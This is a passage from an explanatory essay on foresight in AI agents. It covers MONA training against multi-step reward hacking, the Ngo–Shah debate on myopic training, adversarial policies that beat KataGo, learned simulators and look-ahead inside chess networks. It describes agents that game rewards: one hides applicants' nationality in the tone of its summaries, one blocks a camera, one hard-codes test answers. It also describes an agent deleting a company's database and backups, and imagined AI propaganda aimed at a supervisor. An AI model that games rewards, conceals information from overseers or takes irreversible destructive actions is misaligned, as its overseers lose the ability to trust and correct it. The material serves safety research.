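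MONA did well on the loan task even though nothing in the rewards encouraged useful summaries. Lindner explained to Filan that the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so the model could repeat whatever seemed relevant. Lindner would expect worse decisions if the applications were long and the summaries had to be short, unless the overseer also rated whether the summaries contained the right information.

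The third environment, Camera Dropbox, allowed longer plans. An agent moves around a 4×4 grid for up to 50 steps and is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. The reward is 1 for each box pushed into the hole and −0.01 for any step that doesn't push one in. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both. Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the value estimates of a policy that always pushes in just one box.

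They also varied how many steps of reward the agent optimised, from 1 (MONA) to 50 (ordinary reinforcement learning). With accurate approval, the agent behaved as intended at a horizon of one step and learned to block the camera as the horizon grew. They then added random errors to the approval, with a standard deviation of up to 0.9, nearly as large as the reward for a box. The agent now needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but it could still do so without hacking over a range of horizons, such as Lindner's example of 5 to 15 steps.

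The end of that range depends on how many steps the hack takes. When the researchers changed the environment so that blocking the camera required more boxes, the agent could safely optimise further ahead. Developers of a real system wouldn't know the length of the shortest hack. Random errors are fairly harmless, as Lindner acknowledged, because they are unlikely to favour every step of a hack, but a human overseer might make the same mistake every time.

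### Why the overseer can't wait and see

Letting the overseer check what an action led to would make approval more accurate, but it can bring the hacks back. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen model, which made the loan decision, and used the resulting reward as the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the tone influenced the frozen model. MONA still trained each step separately, but the reward from the second step was now part of the rating for the first.

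Farquhar and colleagues rank the possible sources of approval by how much they depend on results. The safest option is for the overseer to approve only actions that would help with a plan the overseer could carry out. This is very restrictive, so they expect it will often be better for the overseer to judge whether an action looks useful, assuming the agent will continue the task. A prediction market might be more accurate but riskier. Traders could notice that a summary secretly contains nationality, predict a high reward, and push up the approval without telling the overseer why. At the far end, the overseer waits for the real outcome and works backwards from it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

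MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the coding task, the model sometimes wrote code that just listed the expected answer to each test, and the researchers relied on the length penalty to discourage this. The command that deleted PocketOS's database and backups was also a single step. Lindner advises choosing the largest step in which the agent couldn't do catastrophic harm, which requires developers to know what the agent can do.

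### What the agent gives up

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way, because nothing in its training maximises the total. In the loan task, its decisions were right about 70% of the time instead of nearly always. The lower reward was intended, and in the coding task the real quality of the work went up. But both tasks were designed with faulty rewards, so they show that MONA can help when the reward is wrong and give little evidence of how much it reduces performance when the reward is right.

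In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, known as move 37, that experts at first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would find it difficult or impossible to learn such a move, because an overseer would not have seen its value. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this overstated the difficulty, since commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Filan suggested training a Go program with a strong amateur's judgement as the approval and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. This would be a good experiment because nobody disputes who won a game of Go. The reward is therefore certainly right, and the experiment would measure how much playing strength is lost by relying on human oversight.

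MONA also requires the overseer to rate every step, which adds work. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking by other means.

Developers could reduce the cost by training a model to predict the ratings. Heath (2026) tried this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* with two simple classifiers, one predicting the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities. The first two rows below come from the data released with the original paper, and the last row shows the best run with learned approval.

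| Training | Blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes | Pushed in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The absence of hacking in the last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to exploit it. Heath also ran most settings only once. One classifier learned to recognise the hack from labelled examples, but MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise it.

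Lindner pointed out that developers already train chatbots much as MONA prescribes, by optimising single responses for a learned model of human preferences. Chatbots trained this way can learn to tell users what they want to hear, a reward hack that takes only one step.

### The same behaviour from either kind of feedback

In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah trace one of their main concerns to *Arguments Against Myopic Training*, which the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo wrote in 2020, before MONA existed. Ngo was writing about any training with γ = 0 in which a supervisor's approval supplies the foresight.

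Part of the argument is that approval feedback is harder to give than ordinary rewards. If an agent sends an email in ordinary training, the supervisor can wait for the reply before giving a reward, and the algorithm will credit the email for it. With approval feedback, the supervisor has to judge the email immediately. Similarly, it is easy to say who won a game of Go, but to rate each of AlphaGo's moves, someone would have had to understand Go about as well as AlphaGo.

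Ngo also argued that this extra work doesn't buy any inherent safety. The ideal approval signal is the optimal Q-function, which already includes everything that follows from an action, and an agent trained on it has as much reason to plan as one trained on the rewards themselves. The conversion works in the other direction too. An optimal Q-function satisfies Q(s, a) = R + γ max Q(s′, a′), so putting any approval function M in place of Q and solving for the reward gives

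$$R(s, a, s') = M(s, a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s', a')$$

An agent trained to maximise the long-run total of R will prefer the same actions as one trained only to maximise M at each step.

For example, suppose that in a two-step version of the backup problem, γ is 0.9, making a copy carries a penalty of 1, and having no copy leads to an expected loss of 10 the next day.

| Situation | Action | Approval M | Converted reward R |
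|---|---|---|---|
| Session ends | Make a copy | −1 | −1 − 0.9 × 0 = −1 |
| Session ends | Skip it | −9 | −9 − 0.9 × (−10) = 0 |
| Next day, with a copy | Carry on | 0 | 0 |
| Next day, without a copy | Carry on | −10 | −10 |

The short-sighted agent compares −1 for making the copy with −9 for skipping it, so it makes the copy. The far-sighted agent receives 0 at first for skipping but expects −10 a day later, which is worth −9 now, so it also makes the copy. The converted rewards are the original losses, each at the time it occurs.

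### Which mistakes are more dangerous

Rohin Shah, later senior author on the MONA paper, replied to Ngo in 2020. Shah accepted that perfect approval and perfect rewards are interchangeable, but argued that people will provide neither, and that small errors in approval are less likely than small errors in rewards to reinforce something catastrophic.

The backup example illustrates Shah's point. Suppose owners rarely report lost files, so the −10 in the last row becomes −0.5. If the −0.5 is a reward, skipping is now worth 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.45, which is better than −1, and the far-sighted agent stops making copies. If it is an approval rating and the overseer still rates skipping at −9, the short-sighted agent keeps making them. Converting the faulty approval into a reward would give skipping an immediate penalty of 8.55, which exactly offsets the error. The two kinds of feedback are still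 equivalent, but nobody writing a reward directly would think of adding that penalty.

Shah's argument depends on the kinds of mistakes people make rather than their size, because the greatest possible loss is 2ε/(1−γ) whether it is the rewards or the agent's Q values that are off by at most ε. A simple reward rule tends to leave something out, and a far-sighted agent will seek out states where the omission earns it more reward. One well-known agent, trained on the score in a boat-racing game, steered in circles to collect points, and a person watching would not have approved of those turns.

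Ngo answers that the overseer must predict that the disk may fail and judge how bad that would be to arrive at the −9. An overseer who thought the loss was only 0.5 would rate skipping at −0.45, and the approval would then contain the same error as the reward. Ngo expects overseers to normally need such predictions for agents that are good at difficult tasks, because they can't usefully rate unfamiliar actions without predicting the results.

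Manipulation could enter in the same way. Ngo imagines an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor imagines how the book will continue, is influenced by the imagined propaganda, and rates the paragraph more highly. A supervisor who couldn't predict the book in that much detail would be safe from this, but probably also couldn't supervise building a rocket, which requires knowing months in advance which nuts and bolts the rocket will need.

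Shah doubted that people judge actions mainly by predicting outcomes. Shah thought people usually rely on learned habits and rules of thumb, and predict consequences only when something is new. If so, the overseer's foresight would also be amortized. For harder tasks, Shah hoped that AI assistance would keep the overseer more capable than the agent. Ngo had also considered capable overseers, and the two agreed that they differed mainly on whether people can give good approval without estimating consequences.

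The MONA experiments support both Shah and Ngo to some extent. Ordinary training led to hacks in all three environments, and approval that ignored outcomes prevented them, as Shah would expect. Approval based on a frozen model's decisions brought one of the hacks back, as Ngo would expect. We can't tell from either result whether an overseer can predict well enough for a difficult task without also rewarding hacks. The language-model tasks had only two steps and needed little prediction, and in Camera Dropbox the approval came from a policy that already solved the task in the intended way.

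In the interview with Filan, Lindner responded to Ngo's novel-writing example by agreeing that the best policy under approval feedback could include a hack. But Lindner thought training was unlikely to find it, because the agent would have to stumble on a first step that the overseer happened to prefer. Filan replied that the danger comes from overseers with intermediate foresight. An overseer who can't see that a plan will succeed won't approve it, and one who sees exactly how it will succeed can object to the method. A risky overseer might, for example, correctly predict a company's profits without realising that they will come from fraud. Lindner thought such cases would be uncommon, although a prediction market could produce them.

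Ngo and Shah agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic cognition. To get high ratings, for example, an agent could simulate disk failures and work out what the overseer will say. Farquhar and colleagues add that an agent might have goals that differ from its reward, think about its own future, and choose a step that commits it to pursuing those goals later. MONA doesn't reward this, but an agent that reasons this way could still do well in training.

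## Unfamiliar situations and the use of simulators

An agent learns from human ratings, past losses and copied searches during training, but no training covers every situation. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in an agent's training and those it now meets. Given an unfamiliar state, a network still returns a number or an action in the usual form, often with the usual confidence. If the agent acts on that output directly, nothing checks it first. The backup value became outdated because the disk changed, but an estimate can also be wrong from the start if similar states were rare in training.

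Training tends to leave such errors in place because it reduces the average error. If a value estimate is exact except in one state in 100,000, where it is off by 1, the average error is only 0.00001, and fixing that state would barely reduce it. But Singh and Yee's bound on the loss depends on the largest error in any state. A tiny average error doesn't protect the agent if an opponent can steer it into the bad state every time.

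Explicit search is a less reliable remedy than it seems. Although it works out an answer for the state at hand, in practice it also uses learned estimates, and it tends to select actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose an agent has 100 actions that are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.25 on average, or about 0.39 with 10,000 actions. If the agent also has a safe action that it knows to be worth 0.2, it will usually choose one of the worthless actions instead.

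Searching deeper often corrects an overestimate, since an overrated state tends to look worse a few moves later, but it doesn't help if the estimates for the later states are wrong in the same way.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a connected group of opposing stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, was trained by a method like AlphaZero's. Its search applies the exact rules, so its world model is perfect, and its mistakes must come from its learned estimates and the limits of its search.

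Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights, and its training took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. It plays so badly that amateurs beat it. It wins against KataGo by luring the program into forming a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounding and capturing the ring. People find these positions easy to defend.

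The table shows how often the adversary won as KataGo searched more. A visit is roughly one simulation in the search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last row is based on only 50 games, so the true rate could be between about 58% and 84%, but KataGo still lost most of its games after a roughly 2,400-fold increase in search.

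For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. This probably explains why searching helped so little. Most of the positions searched contained the same doomed ring of stones, and the network overrated all of them. The search could detect the problem only in lines of play that came close to the capture.

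Other Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without computer assistance to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

### Repairs to KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a new network using 32 visits. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. The developers kept adding positions, but a new attacker still beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI.

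In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested a later KataGo network and two other repairs, and trained new attackers against each.

| Repair | New attacker's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| More training from ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training a defender and an attacker in turn | 42% |
| A different type of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

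In the nine-round experiment, each defender learned to beat the attackers it had already met, though usually not in every game. The last attacker then won with a slightly different ring, after training that used 26% as much computing power as the defender's. People see little difference between these rings, but the defenders didn't generalise well from one to the next. More search protected against some versions of the attack. Another attacker won 81% of games when the final defender used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096.

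Tseng and colleagues used the vision transformer to test a possible explanation. KataGo's network was convolutional, so it built up its evaluation from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer had suggested that it might have learned a local rule for whether a group is safe, which would fail on large rings. A transformer can relate distant points directly, yet it had the same weakness. They therefore suspect that self-play is the cause. If neither side recognises that a ring is in danger, neither will attack it, and the games will contain little evidence that their estimate of its safety is wrong.

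The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so they don't show whether the attack works on the current KataGo. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he won the deciding game by concentrating on territory rather than fighting. The match isn't evidence about the ring attack.

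### When the simulator is learned too

Outside board games, an agent usually has to learn its world model, and the errors accumulate over a rollout. If each simulated step has an independent probability ε of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in H steps is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$$

With a per-step error rate of ε = 0.02, the chance of at least one mistake is 18% over 10 steps and 87% over 100. The error rate may also rise after the first mistake, because the world model then has to predict what follows from a state that might never occur in reality.

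Real errors aren't independent, though. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, used activity logs to reconstruct what language-model agents believed about their tasks, and compared those beliefs with the actual state. The errors came in clusters. For the same average error rate, when errors cluster, more runs have none, but the runs that go wrong have more. Agents also kept taking individually valid actions after their overall picture of the task had become wrong. In simulated household tasks they could often recover, presumably because they kept receiving new observations, whereas a rollout receives none until it ends.

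Even an accurate simulator can give a wrong prediction if it starts from a wrong description of the situation. If the agent that deleted PocketOS's database had simulated the command while assuming that it affected only test data, the simulation would have shown a harmless deletion.

*R-WOM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models predict what happens on a computer. Three models were shown a screen and an action, and asked which of two similar screens came next. They were right 77–86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the models had to write out a whole procedure, only 50–65% of their plans matched the relevant tutorial. Giving them the tutorial raised this to 85–95%. The second test was small, and the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was also one of the models tested. The two tests also differ in format, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure only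 how errors build up.

Their tests of complete tasks are better evidence. Before acting, an agent simulated several possible actions and chose the one with the best predicted result. Without tutorials, success stopped improving and then declined when simulations went beyond two steps. With tutorials to guide the predictions, success peaked at about three steps. Both horizons are very short compared with the months over which a backup proves useful.

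The table gives success rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tasks in desktop applications (OSWorld) and on websites (WebArena), limited to tasks that had tutorials.

| | OSWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No simulation, no tutorials | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Tutorials only | 27.8% | 32.8% |
| Simulation only | 31.2% | 31.9% |
| Simulation with tutorials | 38.5% | 34.6% |

On OSWorld, tutorials helped only when the agent used them to simulate. On WebArena, the tutorials alone gave most of the improvement. In a further test on tasks without ready-made tutorials, simulation by itself lowered success by 1.4 percentage points for two Claude models and raised it by 0.5 points for the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5. With tutorials synthesised from recorded attempts at other tasks, simulation raised success by about 3.5 points for all three.

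### Agents with an exact simulator

If inaccurate world models were the only obstacle, an agent with a perfect one should do better. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026) with nine vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The models did four interactive tasks, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling in, pushing boxes onto targets and controlling a robot arm. In these tasks the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, where the agent could try an action and see the result without affecting the original.

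Each model ran in three modes. In the first, it had no information about the simulator. In the second, it had this information, and using the simulator was optional. In the third, it had instructions to simulate every action before taking it. The table compares average success in the first two modes.

| Model | Without simulator | With optional simulator | Share of tasks where the model used it |
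|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |

Only the two GPT-5 models improved on average, and only slightly, although GPT-5 gained 12 points on the frozen lake task and 8 on the box-pushing task. Llama 4 Maverick's average fell by 8 percentage points, though Qian and colleagues summarise the declines as up to 5%. Compulsory simulation reduced average success on every task, and by more than optional simulation did.

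The models also answered questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. Five of the nine used it on fewer than 1% of questions, and GPT-5 never did. Access to it barely changed accuracy. This low use may have been sensible, since the generated images were sometimes faulty and many questions could be answered from the original picture.

Qian and colleagues estimate that agents misused about 15% of the predicted rollouts. They conclude that agents struggle mainly to decide what to simulate, interpret the result and act on it. In the interactive tasks, agents often replanned repeatedly without making progress. They also tended to simulate one favoured option to confirm it, when comparing several would have been more informative. This diagnosis is plausible, but it relies partly on GPT-4o's labels for why each attempt succeeded or failed. Agents that made more simulator calls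 failed more often, but perhaps only because they made more calls on harder tasks.

The design of the experiment may also have contributed to the decline. In the procedure Qian and colleagues describe, a simulated action uses one of the agent's limited turns, so an agent that simulated every action once would have only half its turns for real ones. The study also included no Claude or Gemini models, and its newest model was GPT-5, so late-2026 models may well use a simulator better.

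### Learning how far to look ahead

In *Imagine-then-Plan*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose how many steps to simulate before each action, with the option of simulating none. The world model was a language model trained on expert demonstrations and the agent's own attempts. In the simpler version, the agent received no extra training. It chose a horizon, checked the rollout for problems, and decided what to do.

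In the other version, they trained the agent to choose the horizon. They began with actions that experts had taken, and looked for the rollout length that made the agent most likely to choose the same action, minus a penalty for each simulated step. The agent learned to predict these lengths and then practised on the tasks themselves, with the reward

$$r = r_{\text{env}} - \lambda_K K - \lambda_{\text{step}}$$

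where r_env is the reward for the task, K is the number of simulated steps, and the two λ terms are the costs of simulating a step and taking a real one. Long rollouts therefore had to improve the result enough to justify their cost.

With Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, the untrained version completed 35.7% of household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment, compared with 17.1% for a standard agent that reasoned in words before acting. The trained version completed 85.1%, compared with 67.9% for an agent trained only to imitate experts.

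Part of this gain may come from the expert knowledge in the world model, which the untrained agent lacked. An agent trained both to imitate experts and to predict the results of actions completed 82.8% of the tasks without simulating anything when it chose. This was only 2.3 percentage points below the trained version with simulation. In these familiar kinds of tasks, training had already provided most of the benefit that simulation could offer.

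### When to simulate

Suppose an agent's stored answer is wrong with probability q, and acting on it would then cost L. A simulation corrects a wrong answer with probability r, but talks the agent out of a right one with probability f, at a cost of M. If the simulation itself costs k, it is worthwhile when

$$q\,r\,L - (1-q)\,f\,M > k$$

The left-hand side is the average benefit before the cost of simulating. The figures below are invented, with costs in hours of work.

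| Situation | q | r | f | L | M | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task, good simulator | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 10 | 10 | −0.4 |
| Unfamiliar task, good simulator | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 2.1 |
| Unfamiliar task, poor simulator | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 10 | 10 | −0.9 |
| Irreversible deletion, poor simulator | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 3.9 |

In the familiar task, simulation makes things worse even if it uses no extra resources, because the agent already gets most answers right and simulation has more chances to introduce errors than to correct them. This may partly explain why compulsory simulation did badly in Qian and colleagues' experiment. Simulation is more useful in unfamiliar tasks, but only if the simulator is reliable in them. A learned world model may have the same gaps in experience as the policy it is supposed to check. Simulators with an independent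 source of information, such as a copy of the real system or up-to-date documentation, are less likely to repeat the policy's mistakes.

Even a poor simulator can be worth using before an irreversible action, because a wrong deletion could destroy months of work, while wrongly delaying one by half an hour does little harm. The decision to simulate also depends on time, since an agent can usually spend ten minutes on simulation before deleting a database, but not before each of the thousands of small edits in a large project.

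The agent also has to recognise when its stored answer might be wrong, and its confidence is an unreliable guide. Mei and colleagues saved computation by having the agent simulate several actions only when it was unsure of its next move. This method would miss confident mistakes, such as KataGo's estimates of a 99% chance of winning games it was about to lose. An agent can often check whether an action is reversible more easily than whether a situation is unfamiliar, so simulating before any irreversible action is more dependable than simulating only when unsure.

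If the agent has no reliable simulator, it may be able to make the action reversible instead. For example, it could disconnect a storage volume and wait a week before deleting it. If something stops working in the meantime, the data is still there.

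## Look-ahead inside networks that run no search

An agent that calls a separate simulator is visibly looking ahead. An agent without one may still predict the future inside the network that picks its actions, where there are no rollouts to read. If so, its foresight is less amortized than it appears, because it does some of the predicting when it chooses an action. Some researchers have proved what can be inferred about an environment from a competent agent's choices. Others have traced the computation inside trained networks between the input and the action.

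### What an agent's choices reveal

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that you can work out how an environment behaves by questioning a sufficiently competent agent in it. The agent in their proof receives a goal and then chooses actions. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a particular state and then taking a particular action, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of optimal performance. At δ = 0.2, it achieves every goal up to depth n at least 80% as often as the best possible agent.

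Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. By asking the agent to pursue suitable goals and watching its first action, an outsider can produce an estimate P̂ that satisfies

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
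| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 101 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 101 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 10,001 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 101 | 0.014 |

An error limit of 0.71 is useless, since a guess of 0.5 can't be wrong by more than 0.5. At depth 101 the estimate is fairly good. Even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate is enough to estimate the probability to within 0.02, provided it keeps up that rate on goals with 10,001 sub-goals.

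The last row is less encouraging because, when the true probability is 1%, an error of 0.014 means the agent might choose exactly as if the event never happened. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent that has a limited horizon or sometimes fails need not learn about rare transitions. The disasters that precautions guard against, such as disk failures, are often rare.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose we want to know how likely a disk is to fail a stress test. One goal is to press a red button and then get at most k failures in 50 runs of the test, and the other is to press a blue button and then get more than k. The agent can't influence the results, so its best option is to press the button for the more likely outcome. At k = 50 it presses red, because more than 50 failures are impossible. As we lower k, it eventually switches to blue.

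If the true probability of failure is 0.3 and there are 50 tests, the smallest k at which a perfect agent presses red is 15, the median number of failures, which gives an estimate of 15/50 = 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 might already press red at k = 14, for an estimate of 0.28. More tests make the estimate more precise but require greater depth. Fifty tests need a depth of 101, with two sub-goals for each test and one for the button.

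The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent always sees the current state, and that the rules never change. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent losses. After a file is permanently lost, the agent can't return to the states in which it existed, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the kind of loss that backups guard against.

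Richens and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. For agents trained on 10,000 steps of experience, the average error was 0.066 with goals up to depth 10 and 0.031 at depth 200. The method worked even though the agents failed some goals completely. But these agents planned with an explicit world model, so the experiment tests the extraction method and doesn't show that an agent without an explicit model would learn one.

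### Agents that need no model, and agents that choose at random

Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that an agent can act optimally without a world model if all its goals concern the very next state. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but it makes the same choice whether that action works 51% or 99% of the time. If all actions are equally likely to succeed, any choice is optimal, so the agent's choices don't narrow down what that probability is. The theorem doesn't rule out that such an agent has a world model.

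*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes several assumptions of the main theorem. The original proof requires an agent that never chooses at random. The new one allows random choices as long as δ is below ½, because at ½ the agent could toss a coin between the red and blue buttons every time and reveal nothing. Allowing random choices also weakens the guarantee. For P = 0.5, δ = 0 and 50 tests, the limit on the error rises from 0.07 to 0.11.

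Simpler goals are also enough. The outsider can offer the agent a choice between r failures in a row and s successes in a row, and vary r and s, instead of counting failures over 50 tests.

Cifuentes shows that the result can hold even for an agent that can't tell which state it is in. The goals in the proof have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually complete all the tests, and it only has to know which result is more likely. This version might fail if delay reduced the value of success, as it does for any agent with a discount factor below 1. It fails if the goals mention only what the agent can observe.

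### Why a world model need not mean simulation

These theorems are about the information a policy contains. If a table listed the best action for every goal and every possible history, an outsider could extract accurate probabilities from its entries, but an agent using it would only have to find the right row. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it, so their result is compatible with pure amortized foresight.

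No real network could store such a table, because the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with depth. A network that handled them all would probably compute its answers from something more compact, and a world model is an obvious candidate. This argument is plausible but isn't part of the proof, and it doesn't settle whether the network would run the model forward or use it some other way.

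An agent with one fixed goal isn't covered, because recovering the full set of probabilities requires the agent's choices for several goals. In the earlier example of a disk that might fail after 100 steps, the agent makes the backup, but it would do the same for any failure probability above about 14%, so we learn very little about the disk from its choice. We learn even less from the agent that copies files at the end of every session, because it does so whatever the failure probability is.

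"World model" has no settled meaning, which is part of the difficulty. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes that researchers use the term for learned simulators, video generators and much else, and that even a policy can count as containing an implicit world model. Zhu also explains why language models may acquire this kind of knowledge without anyone intending it. A story about someone who deletes a storage volume and loses the backups can teach a model what people do in that situation or what happens afterwards, depending on which part of the text it has to predict.

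A language-model agent therefore probably holds a lot of information about consequences. To find out whether a network uses such information to choose actions, researchers have to look inside it and alter what they find.

### Tracing a future move through a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested the policy network of Leela Chess Zero for look-ahead without the search program that normally runs with it. The network has 15 layers and represents each of the 64 squares separately, so researchers can look for information about a future move on the square where the piece will land.

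In one chess puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook delivers checkmate on h4, the third move counting both players' moves. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, its internal activity for h4 should affect that choice before any rook has moved there.

They tested this by patching, which meant running the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position in which another move was best, then copying the activity for a single square at a single layer from the altered run into the original one. If the network stopped favouring the right move, its choice had depended on information in that activity. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move had an average effect equivalent to cutting the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square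 and the altered square, had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

Ablation means switching off a component to see what depends on it. A transformer passes information between squares through attention heads, and one head in layer 12 often carried information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. Jenner and colleagues set that connection to zero, one of roughly 1.5 million in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18% in the probability of the correct move. They also cut the connections that could carry information about what a piece would do after its future move, such as the rook attacking the king from h4. That had an equally large effect in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

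Finally, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from a network's activity. It identified the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of the network with random weights. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so this result alone would be weak evidence. Together with the patching and ablation results, it is strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one.

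The evidence for look-ahead in Leela is strongest in positions where the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, about 22,500 out of 900,000. 83% of these were of this kind, and the effects were weaker in the rest. They also followed only one line of play, so they didn't test whether the network compares several.

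Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to longer puzzles and found effects for the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh move was hard to decode, though the probe still did better than one trained on a random network, and Cruz thinks this move is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. Patching showed little direct effect from the opponent's moves, although probes could detect them. In 609 puzzles with alternative solutions, disrupting the squares involved in one solution often led the network to choose the other, which suggests that it represents more than one line.

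The newer Leela network discussed earlier found the first move of a forced checkmate about three times in four when the mate was nine moves away. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ, but good play seems to extend somewhat further ahead than the look-ahead researchers have detected. The gap could come from recognition of familiar patterns or from look-ahead that these tools miss.

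### Correct moves that the network abandons

A network that looks ahead correctly may still not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same Leela network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. Its rating rose from 351 at the input to 1,670 after the second-to-last layer and 2,268 at the end. In one puzzle, the preferred move changed from a capture to a check, then to a quiet rook move, and only in the final output to the winning knight sacrifice.

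In many other puzzles, the right move was the top choice in an earlier layer but not in the final one. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". They collected 8,648 of them, using criteria close to those of Jenner and colleagues, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. About 46% ended in checkmate, and roughly half of those were mates in two.

Look-ahead seemed to work normally in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the landing square of the third move still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could identify that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Its late layers also gave more weight than its earlier layers to protecting its own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

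To test whether this caution was the cause, Sandmann and colleagues steered the network by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. When they added a pattern just before the last layer that reduced the emphasis on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%.

This is good evidence that a learned preference for safe play contributes to the problem. But the 71.7% may overstate how often the network had worked out the solution and then dropped it. In the general set, the network with the same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the steering must do more than restore abandoned moves.

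In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the network chose, so comparing just those two positions would have corrected the choice.

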